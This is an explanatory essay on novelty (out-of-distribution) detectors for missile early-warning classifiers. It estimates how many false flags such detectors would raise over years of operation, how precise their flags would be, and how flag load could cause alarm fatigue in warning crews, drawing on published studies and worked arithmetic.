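# False novelty flags and alarm fatigue in peacetime early warning

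## What a novelty flag is and who receives it

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that a military uses to detect missile launches and approaching aircraft. In peacetime it runs around the clock and almost never has an attack to report. Machine-learning software called a classifier could do part of the sorting by assigning each detection to a type, such as a particular kind of missile or a forest fire. A classifier learns from past examples and can make serious errors on an input unlike any of them. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is a second piece of software that guards against such errors. It scores how much an input differs from the detector's reference data and raises a flag when the score passes a set threshold. The worry is that, with constant monitoring, most flags will be mistaken or trivial and the people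 who receive them will stop paying attention.

### The watch in peacetime

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), divides the American system into sensors, computer centres with their communication links, and command posts, a division that still fits. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and computers compare it with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Ground radars then track the missile as a solid object, which gives crews a check based on different physics. In the 1980s, commanders took no significant action on satellite data until a second source confirmed it, unless the first evidence was early and substantial (*Defensive Watch*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985).

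The crews are small. According to *First Warning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the Iranian attacks on Israel in 2024, three dings sound when something looks like a missile, and half a dozen people work on each track. Junior operators call out what they see in the data, crew chiefs agree or disagree, someone checks the trajectory, and a second experienced operator verifies the result before the warning goes out. This takes minutes at most. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) describes the night in January 2020 when Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq. A Space Force general said those missiles were in the air for six minutes. About 25 people worked on the squadron's floor, and they sent the warning within half the time the rules allow, a limit the Space Force keeps secret.

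Most nights are quieter. The same squadron counted about 1,000 missiles in 2020, or roughly three a day. About five years earlier, Buckley Space Force Base put the number of infrared events at about 8,000 a year, or roughly 22 a day. The two figures measure different things in different years, but a crew can work through either load one item at a time.

It stays that way only because software discards most of what the sensors pick up. Hart and Goldwater noted that natural phenomena on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like a launch in the infrared. Engineers have to make the system sensitive enough to detect every missile, but not so sensitive that it overwhelms the crew with irrelevant detections. The senators called that balance "a continuing problem". A novelty detector adds a second threshold with the same trade-off.

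### Score, threshold, flag

Classifiers need a novelty flag because they can otherwise mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that most machine-learning models make a closed-world assumption that the data they meet in use come from the same distribution as their training data. Its example is a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without a detector, the classifier will label the selfie as a food, often with high confidence, because it has only foods to choose from. A classifier that knows twenty missile types and has no detector would likewise label a twenty-first type as one of those twenty.

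Engineers begin with a function that scores how novel an input is. One of the simplest, which *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes, treats an input as suspect if the classifier gives its best guess a low probability. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the reference data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, gives the general rule that a detector flags an input *x* if *f(x)* ≥ λ, where *f(x)* is the novelty score and λ is the threshold.

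Engineers initially have to set the threshold λ using only familiar inputs, the kind on which they trained and tested the classifier, because nobody has a representative collection of unfamiliar ones. They choose the share α of familiar inputs that they are willing to see flagged, and set λ at the score that only that share reaches. With 10,000 reference recordings and an α of 1%, λ is the hundredth-highest score. *DSDE* (2024) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the training distribution, and the p-value is the share of reference inputs that score at least as high as the input does.

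Engineers choose α, the false flag rate, but they can't choose the detection rate, which is the share of truly unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, because it depends on what those inputs turn out to look like. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, mainly object that standard practice leaves the misses uncontrolled. It typically sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs (α = 5%). They count a familiar input as the "positive" case, so their "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector failed to flag, the reverse of a false flag.

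The choice of α also holds only while live data resemble the reference set, and a new sensor can change the data. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has just retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that dates from 1970, and is preparing to field a new generation. A well-known missile seen through a new sensor is an example of what Yang and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the same class of object looks different in the data. A new type of missile would be a semantic shift. A detector calibrated on the old satellites could flag much of the routine traffic from the new ones until engineers rebuilt its reference data. Those flags would strictly be correct, because nobody had tested the classifier on such data, but the crew might regard them as false alarms.

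### What the flag means

A flag means that the classifier may be unfit to judge this input, not that its answer is wrong or that an attack is under way. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* treats fitness and error as separate questions, and concludes only that the output "may not be reliable". A new commercial rocket should raise a flag on its first flight, while a familiar type of missile heading for a city should not.

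A novelty detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they have anything to do with an attack, so the base rate that matters is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. The choice of base rate affects precision, the share of flags that are correct. No one has ever fired a nuclear missile at North America, so if only a flag on such an attack counted as correct, every detector that had ever raised a flag there would have a precision of zero, and precision couldn't distinguish good detectors from bad ones. It can if a flag counts as correct whenever the input is unfamiliar. Precision may still be low, because familiar inputs so outnumber unfamiliar ones that even a small α can yield more false flags than true ones.

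Published tests of novelty detectors usually summarize results with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when one kind of input is more common than the other.

How many false flags the crew receives also depends heavily on where the detector sits in the chain. If it scores every scan of a satellite's sensor, it handles an enormous number of inputs, nearly all of them ordinary background. If it scores only the events that earlier software has picked out, it may handle a few dozen a day. The same α therefore produces far more false flags per shift in the first position than in the second.

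### Four cases

The simplest failure is the false novelty flag, which is a flag on a familiar input. Suppose a country tests a type of missile with hundreds of recordings in the reference set, but the satellite views it at an awkward angle through thin cloud. The novelty score lands just above the threshold λ, so the system flags the launch even though the classifier identified the missile correctly. Some false flags are expected by design, because the engineers set the false-flag rate α above zero.

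A harmless novelty is an input that is truly unfamiliar but is unrelated to any threat and does not mislead the classifier. Albon writes that the retired satellites' infrared sensors also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. If a classifier's training data include fires but no eruptions, the first eruption is a real novelty. If the classifier still labels it "no missile", the flag is correct and the crew does not need to act.

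The detector is useful when a novel object misleads the classifier. Something close to this happened on October 3, 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, built to detect missiles launched from submarines, picked up an old rocket body in a low orbit that was about to decay. The system generated a false launch report that included a point of impact. Hart and Goldwater list the incident without mentioning novelty, and the 1979 software was not a modern classifier. But the system did mistake another object for a missile, so a novelty flag on that track would have been useful.

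The last case is the missed novelty, an unfamiliar input that raises no flag. In an invented example, a new missile has a plume that closely resembles that of a well-known space launcher. The detector scores it as familiar, the classifier labels it a space launch, and the screen shows nothing unusual. Because such failures raise no flag, they are also unlikely to leave much in the public record.

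The study of alarms has an older distinction between false alarms and nuisance alarms. A false alarm, in the strict sense, has no stimulus in the outside world. In June 1980, for example, a faulty chip at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) put the digit 2, at random, into messages where the number of incoming missiles should have read zero. A nuisance alarm has a real stimulus that needs no response, such as an animal at a fence. A harmless novelty produces a nuisance alarm, while a false novelty flag is a false alarm about unfamiliarity, even though the missile behind it may be real. The difference matters a great deal to engineers, because a more accurate detector raises fewer false flags but still correctly flags harmless novelties. In either case, the person at the console has no action to take.

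### What a flag costs the crew

The easiest response to a novelty flag is to log it. Operators already keep logs, and DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a US military profile of one operator, credits her logs with making handovers between shifts smoother. Logging a flag takes the crew little or no effort at the time, but somebody else later spends an hour reading about it. The entry can help engineers improve the classifier, though too late for the event that caused the flag.

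A second look takes more staff time. In the design of Yamada and colleagues, a person reviews every flagged input to decide whether it is unfamiliar, and also reviews a random sample of the unflagged ones. On a warning floor, that person comes from a crew of about six, and the two-person rule may require a second reviewer, all while the reporting clock is running. Yamada and colleagues think the extra review is worthwhile in high-risk settings. They give the medical example of a scan that wrongly suggests cancer, which leads to more tests, whereas a missed cancer can kill. This argument is persuasive for one patient, but less persuasive for the thousandth flag of the year, when the same few people have had to review all the earlier ones.

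The drastic response is to set the classifier aside and work out the missile's type from the sensor data by hand. This slows the crew down and, if the flag was false, discards a correct answer. It is hard to say how much worse the crew would do this way. According to DVIDS, the operator in the profile was always faster and more accurate than an automated task on her own system. But the profile is a publicity piece about one gifted specialist and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how an average crew would manage on a night like April 13, 2024, when Iran launched some 300 missiles and drones.

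Over months, false flags can cause alarm fatigue, in which operators respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after many alarms that needed no response. The cry-wolf effect is narrower. It is a failure or delay in responding to a true alarm because of earlier false ones. Psychologists who study alarms also distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while it is silent. With a novelty detector, an operator complies by doubting the classifier when a flag appears, and relies by trusting the classifier when no flag appears. An operator could stop complying but keep relying, which would be the worst combination for catching a misleading novelty.

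Serving crews play down the danger. A lieutenant in one of the warning squadrons told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, given the importance of the mission, "it's hard to lose focus". He may be right about himself, but an officer's comment to a friendly magazine is weak evidence, and he was talking about missile alerts, not a stream of flags about a classifier's quality.

### Whether anyone runs one

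No public record found up to early October 2026 shows a novelty detector running on missile-warning or air-defence data, though a classified one may exist. Officials have mostly written about AI they would like to have. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, an account of the Space Force's plans for AI, mentions a tool to help a warning unit instantly determine what type of missile it is tracking, but only as an example of what such tools "could include". It is therefore unclear whether even the classifier that a novelty detector would guard is in service.

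In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that fuses sensor data into "confidence-scored alerts" with a delay of no more than five seconds, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit also complained that existing tools struggle to keep their threat models current, which is the problem novelty detectors address. A confidence score does not solve this problem, because a classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Lockheed Martin's marketing piece *From Earth to Orbit* describes AI that goes through satellite data in seconds and picks out changes that could indicate a threat, a description that could fit either a novelty detector or an ordinary classifier.

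The closest publicly known tool monitors the health of satellites, not what a warning sensor sees on the ground. The Aerospace Corporation and Google are building this proof-of-concept tool to look for unusual patterns in satellites' reports on their own condition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), an academic review, found that detectors for satellite and other remote-sensing data had received relatively little attention, though it cites a few studies, one of them on radar images.

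The evidence on false flags therefore has to come from similar detectors that researchers have tested on other kinds of data. The evidence on the people who would have to answer those flags has to come from crews who have dealt with other kinds of alarm in similar systems.

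## How many false flags to expect over years of operation

The expected number of false flags is the number of familiar inputs multiplied by α, the false flag rate, whatever method produces the novelty score. Two detectors with the same α on the same feed will produce the same number of false flags on average, even if one is much better at catching unfamiliar inputs.

### One input every ten seconds

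A detector that scores a single feed once every 10 seconds handles 8,640 inputs a day and 3,153,600 a year. That interval is realistic for a warning satellite. CSIS's *Defense Support Program (DSP)* gives 10 seconds as the time between looks at the same place for these older American warning satellites. Launches were rare by comparison. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*, the four DSP satellites in orbit by June 30, 1973 had detected 1,014 launches, while any one of them would make more than three million sweeps in a year. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes detectors elsewhere that already work continuously, comparing each new input with the training data.

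Nearly every input on such a feed is familiar, so α times the total gives the number of false flags to within rounding.

| False flag rate α | One feed, per day | One feed, per year | 20 feeds, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 157,680 | 8,640 |
| 1% | 86 | 31,536 | 1,728 |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 3,154 | 173 |
| One in a million | 0.009 | 3.2 | 0.17 |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the usual setting in research, one feed produces a false flag about every three minutes. At 1% it produces one every 17 minutes, at 0.1% one every three hours or slightly less, and at one in a million one about every four months. Engineers choose these rates, but the rates measured in tests can be higher.

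Treating a whole sweep as one input is also a favorable assumption. A detector that divided each sweep into 1,000 patches of ground and scored every patch would process 3.15 billion inputs a year and raise a thousand times as many false flags at the same α.

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, assumes that one computer-security analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, checking the flags from one feed with an α of 1% would take seven hours a day. With 20 feeds it would take 144 hours a day, or six analysts on duty around the clock, which is about as many people as work on a missile track. Even at 0.1%, the 20 feeds would need 14 hours a day. The conversion is rough, because a warning crew does a different job from a network analyst and an operator could log a flag in seconds. But it suggests that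 1% is far too high for 20 feeds if anyone is supposed to examine the flags.

A commander might reasonably ask for no more than one false flag a year from all 20 feeds together. The feeds produce about 63 million inputs a year, so α would have to be about 1.6 in 100 million. Engineers would struggle to set that threshold, because with 10,000 reference recordings the strictest α they can read directly off the data is one in 10,000. They would need 63 million familiar inputs to expect a single score as high as the threshold they want. With fewer, they would have to guess the shape of the distribution's tail.

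### How many of the flags are correct

Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

Here *π* is the base rate of unfamiliar inputs and *d* is the detection rate. Suppose the feed brings 10 unfamiliar inputs a year and the detector correctly flags nine of them. At an α of 1%, it also raises 31,536 false flags a year, so its precision is about 0.03%, or one correct flag in 3,500. Precision is about 0.006% at an α of 5% and 0.3% at 0.1%. It becomes respectable, at 74%, only when α is one in a million.

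The 10 unfamiliar inputs a year are a guess, since nobody has published a count for a real warning feed, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is far too low. With 100 a year, precision at an α of 1% would still be only 0.3%. Half of the flags would be correct at that α only if the feed contained about 35,000 unfamiliar inputs a year, or 95 a day, and with that many, retraining the classifier would be more useful than adding a detector.

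The 74% figure overstates the detector's performance because it is based on a detection rate that stays at 90% while α falls from 5% to one in a million. Engineers lower α by raising the threshold, which also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs. The size of this increase depends on how the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, suppose the two sets of novelty scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the detector to catch 90% of unfamiliar inputs at an α of 5%. That is a good detector, with an AUROC of about 98%.

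| α | Precision if detection stays at 90% | Detection with bell curves | Precision with bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006% | 90% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 73% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 43% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 74% | 3% | 10% |

At a false-flag rate of one in a million, this detector would catch one unfamiliar input every three years and miss about 29. Its crew would see few false flags but have almost no protection against unfamiliar inputs. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more cleanly would do better, but raising the threshold would not help any detector catch more of them.

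A laboratory test can easily make a detector look far more precise than it is in operation. Erbacher complains that researchers' test sets contain far too many positive cases and cites one in which they make up 40% of the data. A detector with an α of 1% and a detection rate of 90% would have a precision of 98% if 40% of its inputs were unfamiliar, but its precision on the feed is 0.03%.

The phrase "false alarm rate" can also mislead. Erbacher found papers that used it for the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of real attacks that the system missed. If a supplier promised "a 1% false alarm rate" in the first sense, the single feed would produce 31,536 false flags a year. In the second sense, with nine correct flags a year, it would produce one false flag every 11 years.

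### During a missile's flight

A crew can't judge from a yearly total how likely a false flag is during a missile attack. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and in that time the feed delivers 180 inputs. If false flags occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number (180 × α). At an α of 5%, *m* is nine and a false flag is nearly certain. At 1% the chance is 83%, at 0.1% it is 16%, and at one in a million it is 0.02%.

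If a false flag came while missiles were in the air, the crew would have to decide whether to doubt the classifier when they had little time to check it, and shorter flights would leave them less. Iran's missiles of January 2020 flew for six minutes, or 36 inputs, which gives a 30% chance of a false flag at an α of 1%. With 20 feeds and a 30-minute flight, the chance of at least one false flag is 97% even at an α of 0.1%.

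### Novelties that need no response

The counts so far leave out harmless novelties. With these included, the expected number of flags is α times the number of familiar inputs, plus the expected number of harmless novelties detected, plus the expected number of detected novelties that mislead the classifier.

Suppose eight of the 10 unfamiliar inputs a year are harmless. At an α of one in a million and a detection rate of 90%, the crew gets about 12 flags a year, of which three are false, seven are harmless and two matter. Precision is 74%, but only 15% of the flags call for any action. Removing every false flag would raise that share to only 20%. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the harmless novelties would risk excluding dangerous ones too, because the novelty score measures only unfamiliarity.

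*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, to test how well it would catch a classifier's mistakes. The simulation covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two neural networks. When the images were unfamiliar only because the researchers had blurred, brightened or pixelated them, the detector rejected many correct answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier that was right on 94% of the original images was still right on 80% of moderately brightened ones. If the brightened images count as unfamiliar, the perfect detector flags all of them, and four out of five flags fall on correct answers.

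By contrast, when images showed objects that the classifier had no label for, every flag marked an error, because the classifier couldn't have been right. That doesn't fully apply to missile warning, where a classifier can correctly label its first volcanic eruption "no missile". The perfect detector also missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the tests with new kinds of object, because those errors occurred on familiar images. A crew could therefore tolerate the harmless flags and still be exposed to some of the mistakes the detector was meant to catch.

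The crew usually can't tell on sight which flags are harmless. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, judge a novelty by its "regret", the extra loss an agent suffers by not acting as well as it could have. They point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known, so regret can be assessed only afterwards. In their example, software controls a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. They changed the strength of gravity and the length of the pole without telling the software, and were surprised that reasonable changes made no difference to how well the cart balanced the pole. Other changes, such as a push too weak to counter gravity, made it fail. Both kinds of change were novel, and only the outcome showed which were harmless.

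### Why false flags arrive in bursts

The Poisson figures assume that inputs are independent, but two looks at the same scene 10 seconds apart are closely related. If thin cloud lifts the novelty score above the threshold at one look, the cloud will still be there at the next. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics among the causes of shifted data. All of these last much longer than 10 seconds, and weather or a sensor fault can affect thousands of inputs in a row.

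Bursts don't change the mean number of false flags per year, but they make daily counts much more uneven. An α of 0.1% gives 3,154 false flags a year, or 8.6 a day. If the flags were independent, most days would have similar counts, and the crew would see more than 20 in a day about once in 10 years. If each cause instead produced 30 flags in a row, over five minutes, the same yearly total would come in 105 bursts. Three days in four would have no false flags, about 12 days a year would have 60 or more, and about one day a year would have 90 or more.

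Bursts also change the odds during a missile's flight. With independent flags, the chance of a false flag in 30 minutes was 16%. With bursts of 30, it drops below 1%, but when a burst does overlap the flight, the crew gets about 26 false flags on average. Bursts are preferable to independent flags if their causes are unrelated to the attack. If the causes are related, because the crew has switched a sensor to an unusual mode or because smoke and fires fill the scene, bursts will tend to occur during the flight, and the yearly average is of very little use in predicting them. Waiting for several flags in a row before sounding an alarm would remove many isolated flags, but it would not remove these bursts.

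Harmless novelties can produce the worst bursts of false flags. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022), on software that identifies what people in a video are doing, gives the example of someone knocking over a camera. The activities haven't changed, but because the picture is now sideways, the software may continuously report new ones. On the 10-second feed, a day of this would raise 8,640 flags, as many as nearly three years of ordinary false flags at an α of 0.1%, or about 2,700 years' worth at one in a million.

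The yearly mean holds steady only if α already reflects such days. If engineers set the threshold using six weeks of clear weather, α will be right for clear weather. When the weather changes, both the mean and the worst day's count of false flags will rise, and the engineers and crew will have had no warning from the calibration data.

### Three years of silence

Suppose a purchaser wants 95% confidence that the single feed will give fewer than one false flag a year. Even a trial with no false flags would have to last about three years. If the true rate were exactly one a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*T*), which falls to 5% when *T* reaches 3.0.

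Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths. If none of *n* patients has suffered a complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. The exact limit, derived in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is practically the same for large *n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators hold drug companies to the rule when a trial finds no case of a side effect. If three years of the feed, or 9,460,800 inputs, produce no false flags, the upper limit is one in 3,153,600 inputs, or one false flag a year.

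Three years is enough only if the detector raises no false flags in that time. Even a detector that averages one false flag every two years, half the rate the purchaser allows, has only a 22% chance of doing that. A single false flag during the trial raises the time needed to about 4.7 years. Someone also has to establish, for every flag, whether the input really was familiar.

Twenty feeds running at once complete three years of operation in 55 days. The purchaser can use this combined time to assess a typical feed if the feeds are alike and independent, but a faulty software update that reached all 20 would break that independence. To show that all 20 together produce fewer than one false flag a year, the purchaser still needs three calendar years without a false flag on any of them. Adding up 20 separate limits of one a year shows only that the total is below 20 a year. The sum is also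 overly cautious because each limit is already cautious, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about combining limits from the rule of three.

Bursts make the test much harder. If false flags come 30 at a time, three years without a flag show only that bursts come less than once a year, which could still mean nearly 30 flags a year. To show that the flags themselves average less than one a year, the purchaser would have to show that bursts come less than once in 30 years, and that takes 90 years without a flag. No one would wait that long, so the purchaser would have to write the requirement in terms of bursts or accept a weaker claim.

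Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for software failures in general. By their Bayesian calculation, an observer with no prior knowledge who sees software run for a time *t* without failure should give even odds that it will last another *t*. Three silent years on the feed would therefore leave a 50% chance of a false flag in the next three years, and a 25% chance of one in the next year. They were concerned with far stricter targets, such as the civil airliner goal of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours just to give the software even odds of running another billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate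 extreme reliability by statistical testing. One false flag a year is a modest target by comparison, since the three-year test takes about 26,000 hours.

The three years must all come from the same detector. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time again. A retrained classifier, a new threshold or a new satellite would also restart the three years. They also insist that the test inputs match those of real use, so a warning feed would have to be tested through the real seasons. Successive repairs also bring smaller improvements. In test data from one command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th.

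Engineers start with the reference data and perhaps years of records from similar sensors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for using such knowledge openly, and warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when somebody later uses it in a decision as if it were the best estimate. A planner would make this mistake by staffing a warning centre for one false flag a year because that was the upper limit after three years without one. Old records can shorten the trial if they resemble the new feed, but they may be worth very little after a change of satellite.

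### Axelsson's argument from computer security

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He expanded the paper in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. In his opening example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

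He then imagined a small office with a few dozen computers that write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, so that two events a day are break-ins. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, 66% of the alarms are genuine. (A misprint in the 1999 version makes this 0.66%.) Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces the figure to 58%, so he concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what such a system can do. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the office gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most about 2% of the alarms are genuine. He wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

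The same base-rate arithmetic applies to novelty flags, and the number of false flags is just as surprising. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They only later traced the excess to the base rate. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) raises the same problem for software that looks for damage in photographs of structures.

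If anything, his base rate understates the difficulty. He assumed that two events in 100,000 were break-ins, whereas 10 unfamiliar inputs a year on the 10-second feed are about three in a million, six times rarer. For two-thirds of the flags to be correct, even with perfect detection, the feed would need an α of about 1.6 in a million. However, he assumed a constant rate, and a warning system's rate varies. If 20 of the 180 inputs in one half-hour of a raid were unfamiliar, a detector with an α of 1% would raise 18 correct flags and fewer than two false ones. Its flags, nearly always false in peacetime, would be right more than 90% of the time during the raid, but by then the crew would have been judging it for years on mostly false flags.

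False-alarm estimates carry over badly from one system to another because they depend heavily on the unit being scored. Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing an event at 10 records. Erbacher scored every packet entering a large network, about 120 million an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, he calculated roughly 442,700 false alarms an hour, which would require 36,900 analysts on every shift. That workload rules out using such a detector on raw packets, but the detector might still be useful further down the chain. Erbacher accepts that scoring whole sessions would be less of a problem.

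A warning system could reduce false flags in the same way. Buckley Space Force Base's old count was about 8,000 infrared events a year, and the 10-second feed has nearly 400 times as many inputs. If the detector scored only those events, an α of 1% would yield 80 false flags a year instead of 31,536. If 10 unfamiliar events occurred each year and the detector caught 90% of them, 10% of its flags would be correct, and at an α of 0.1% more than half would be. This is the strongest reason to doubt that novelty flags must overwhelm a crew, but it depends on the earlier software, which may discard an unfamiliar object before the detector scores it.

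Axelsson also reassured readers that when nothing is flagged, the chance that nothing is wrong is close to 100% by his formula, almost regardless of the detector's quality. The chance is this high because the base rate is so low. On the feed, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs would miss one a year among more than three million inputs. Even an unplugged detector would miss only 10, so the high percentage is no evidence that the detector works.

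The weakest assumption is about how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson supposed a single security officer with other duties, whereas a warning crew has half a dozen trained people with no other job that night. He thought most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false, but he had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and borrowed from studies of power stations, mills and ships. He said he believed a low share of genuine alarms would quickly teach the officer to ignore them all, and called for more research. The 2022 developers took the opposite view, and preferred to give analysts more false alerts to sort through than risk missing an attack. Bayes' rule can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how people behave and how many alarms they can handle in an hour.

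Axelsson checked whether detectors could meet his standard of one false alarm in 100,000 with 70% detection, using the best figures from three published evaluations. Some systems that looked for known patterns of attack came close. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual and so most resemble a novelty detector, had false alarm rates at least 10 times too high. Across all the systems that fell short, the rates were 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would be genuine. He suspected that the largest evaluation, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, made false alarms too easy to avoid, because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic.

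## False flag rates measured in tests of detectors

In most recent tests of novelty detectors, researchers choose the false flag rate α in advance, usually 5% or 1%, instead of measuring it. They then measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. The lowest α stated in the tests below is 0.5%, which would mean 43 false flags a day on the 10-second feed. One simulation counted false alarms over time, and its results ranged from none in 30 days to one a day, depending on how much data the software had.

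### How AUROC hides the alarm load

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but it is also an average over all thresholds. If *d*(α) is the detection rate at a false flag rate of α, then

AUROC = ∫₀¹ *d*(α) dα

and every α from 0 to 100% counts equally. A warning system could use only rates well below 0.1%, which make up less than a thousandth of the average.

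Ranking detectors by AUROC can put the wrong one first, as two invented examples show. Detector A scores one familiar input in 1,000 above every unfamiliar input, perhaps because of sun glint, and scores all other familiar inputs below every unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is 99.9%, but it catches nothing until α reaches 0.1%, which means more than 3,000 false flags a year on the feed. Detector B scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one, and scores the other 10% no differently from familiar inputs. Its AUROC is only 95%, but it catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs with no false flags.

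AUROC is nevertheless the standard score on the leaderboard of OpenOOD, a widely used set of image tests, according to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025). It is still one of the two main scores in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026). *STOOD-X methodology* counts AUROC's independence from any threshold as an advantage. That independence makes methods easier to compare, but a crew has to work with one threshold.

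For their July benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander flown by a trained program. At each time step the detectors received data such as the lander's position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal flights. They then tried nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each, and started the fault a third of the way through. They compared the scores after that point with scores from the same moments of a matching normal flight. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the faulty time steps and counted how many normal time steps it also flagged. The table gives the results for five of the faults, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC for it.

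| Fault | AUROC | Normal time steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Lander moves 2.2 times as far per step | 92.7% | 17.0% |
| Engine control sticks | 91.9% | 50.9% |
| Movements grow gradually | 86.9% | 48.7% |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 69.7% | 84.6% |

The AUROC for the stuck engine control is less than one point below that for the enlarged movements, but the false flag rate is three times as high. The stuck control's false flag rate is also slightly higher than the gradual fault's, although the gradual fault's AUROC is five points worse. Small departures from normal were also much harder to catch. When the lander moved 1.15 times as far per step, instead of 2.2 times, the share of normal steps flagged rose from 17.0% to 69.5%.

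Averaged over all nine faults, the best detector flagged 37.8% of normal time steps and the worst flagged 80.6%. These rates are too high for practical use, because Mittag and colleagues required the detectors to catch 95% of every fault, including those that barely show in the data. They could set that threshold only because they knew which time steps were faulty. The results also come from one simple game with one control program, and the paper presents them as a worked example of its benchmark, not a general ranking.

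### Two meanings of "false positive rate at 95%"

The other common score is the "false positive rate at 95%", or FPR95, and it has two opposite meanings. Many image benchmarks use the same convention as Yamada and colleagues, with a familiar input as the "positive" case. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as well. *ProtoGCD* (2025), a paper on sorting images into known and new categories, uses this definition. The bell-curve detector from the previous section, which catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs at an α of 5%, would give these counts:

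| Threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar inputs | 50 | 950 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar inputs | 900 | **100** |

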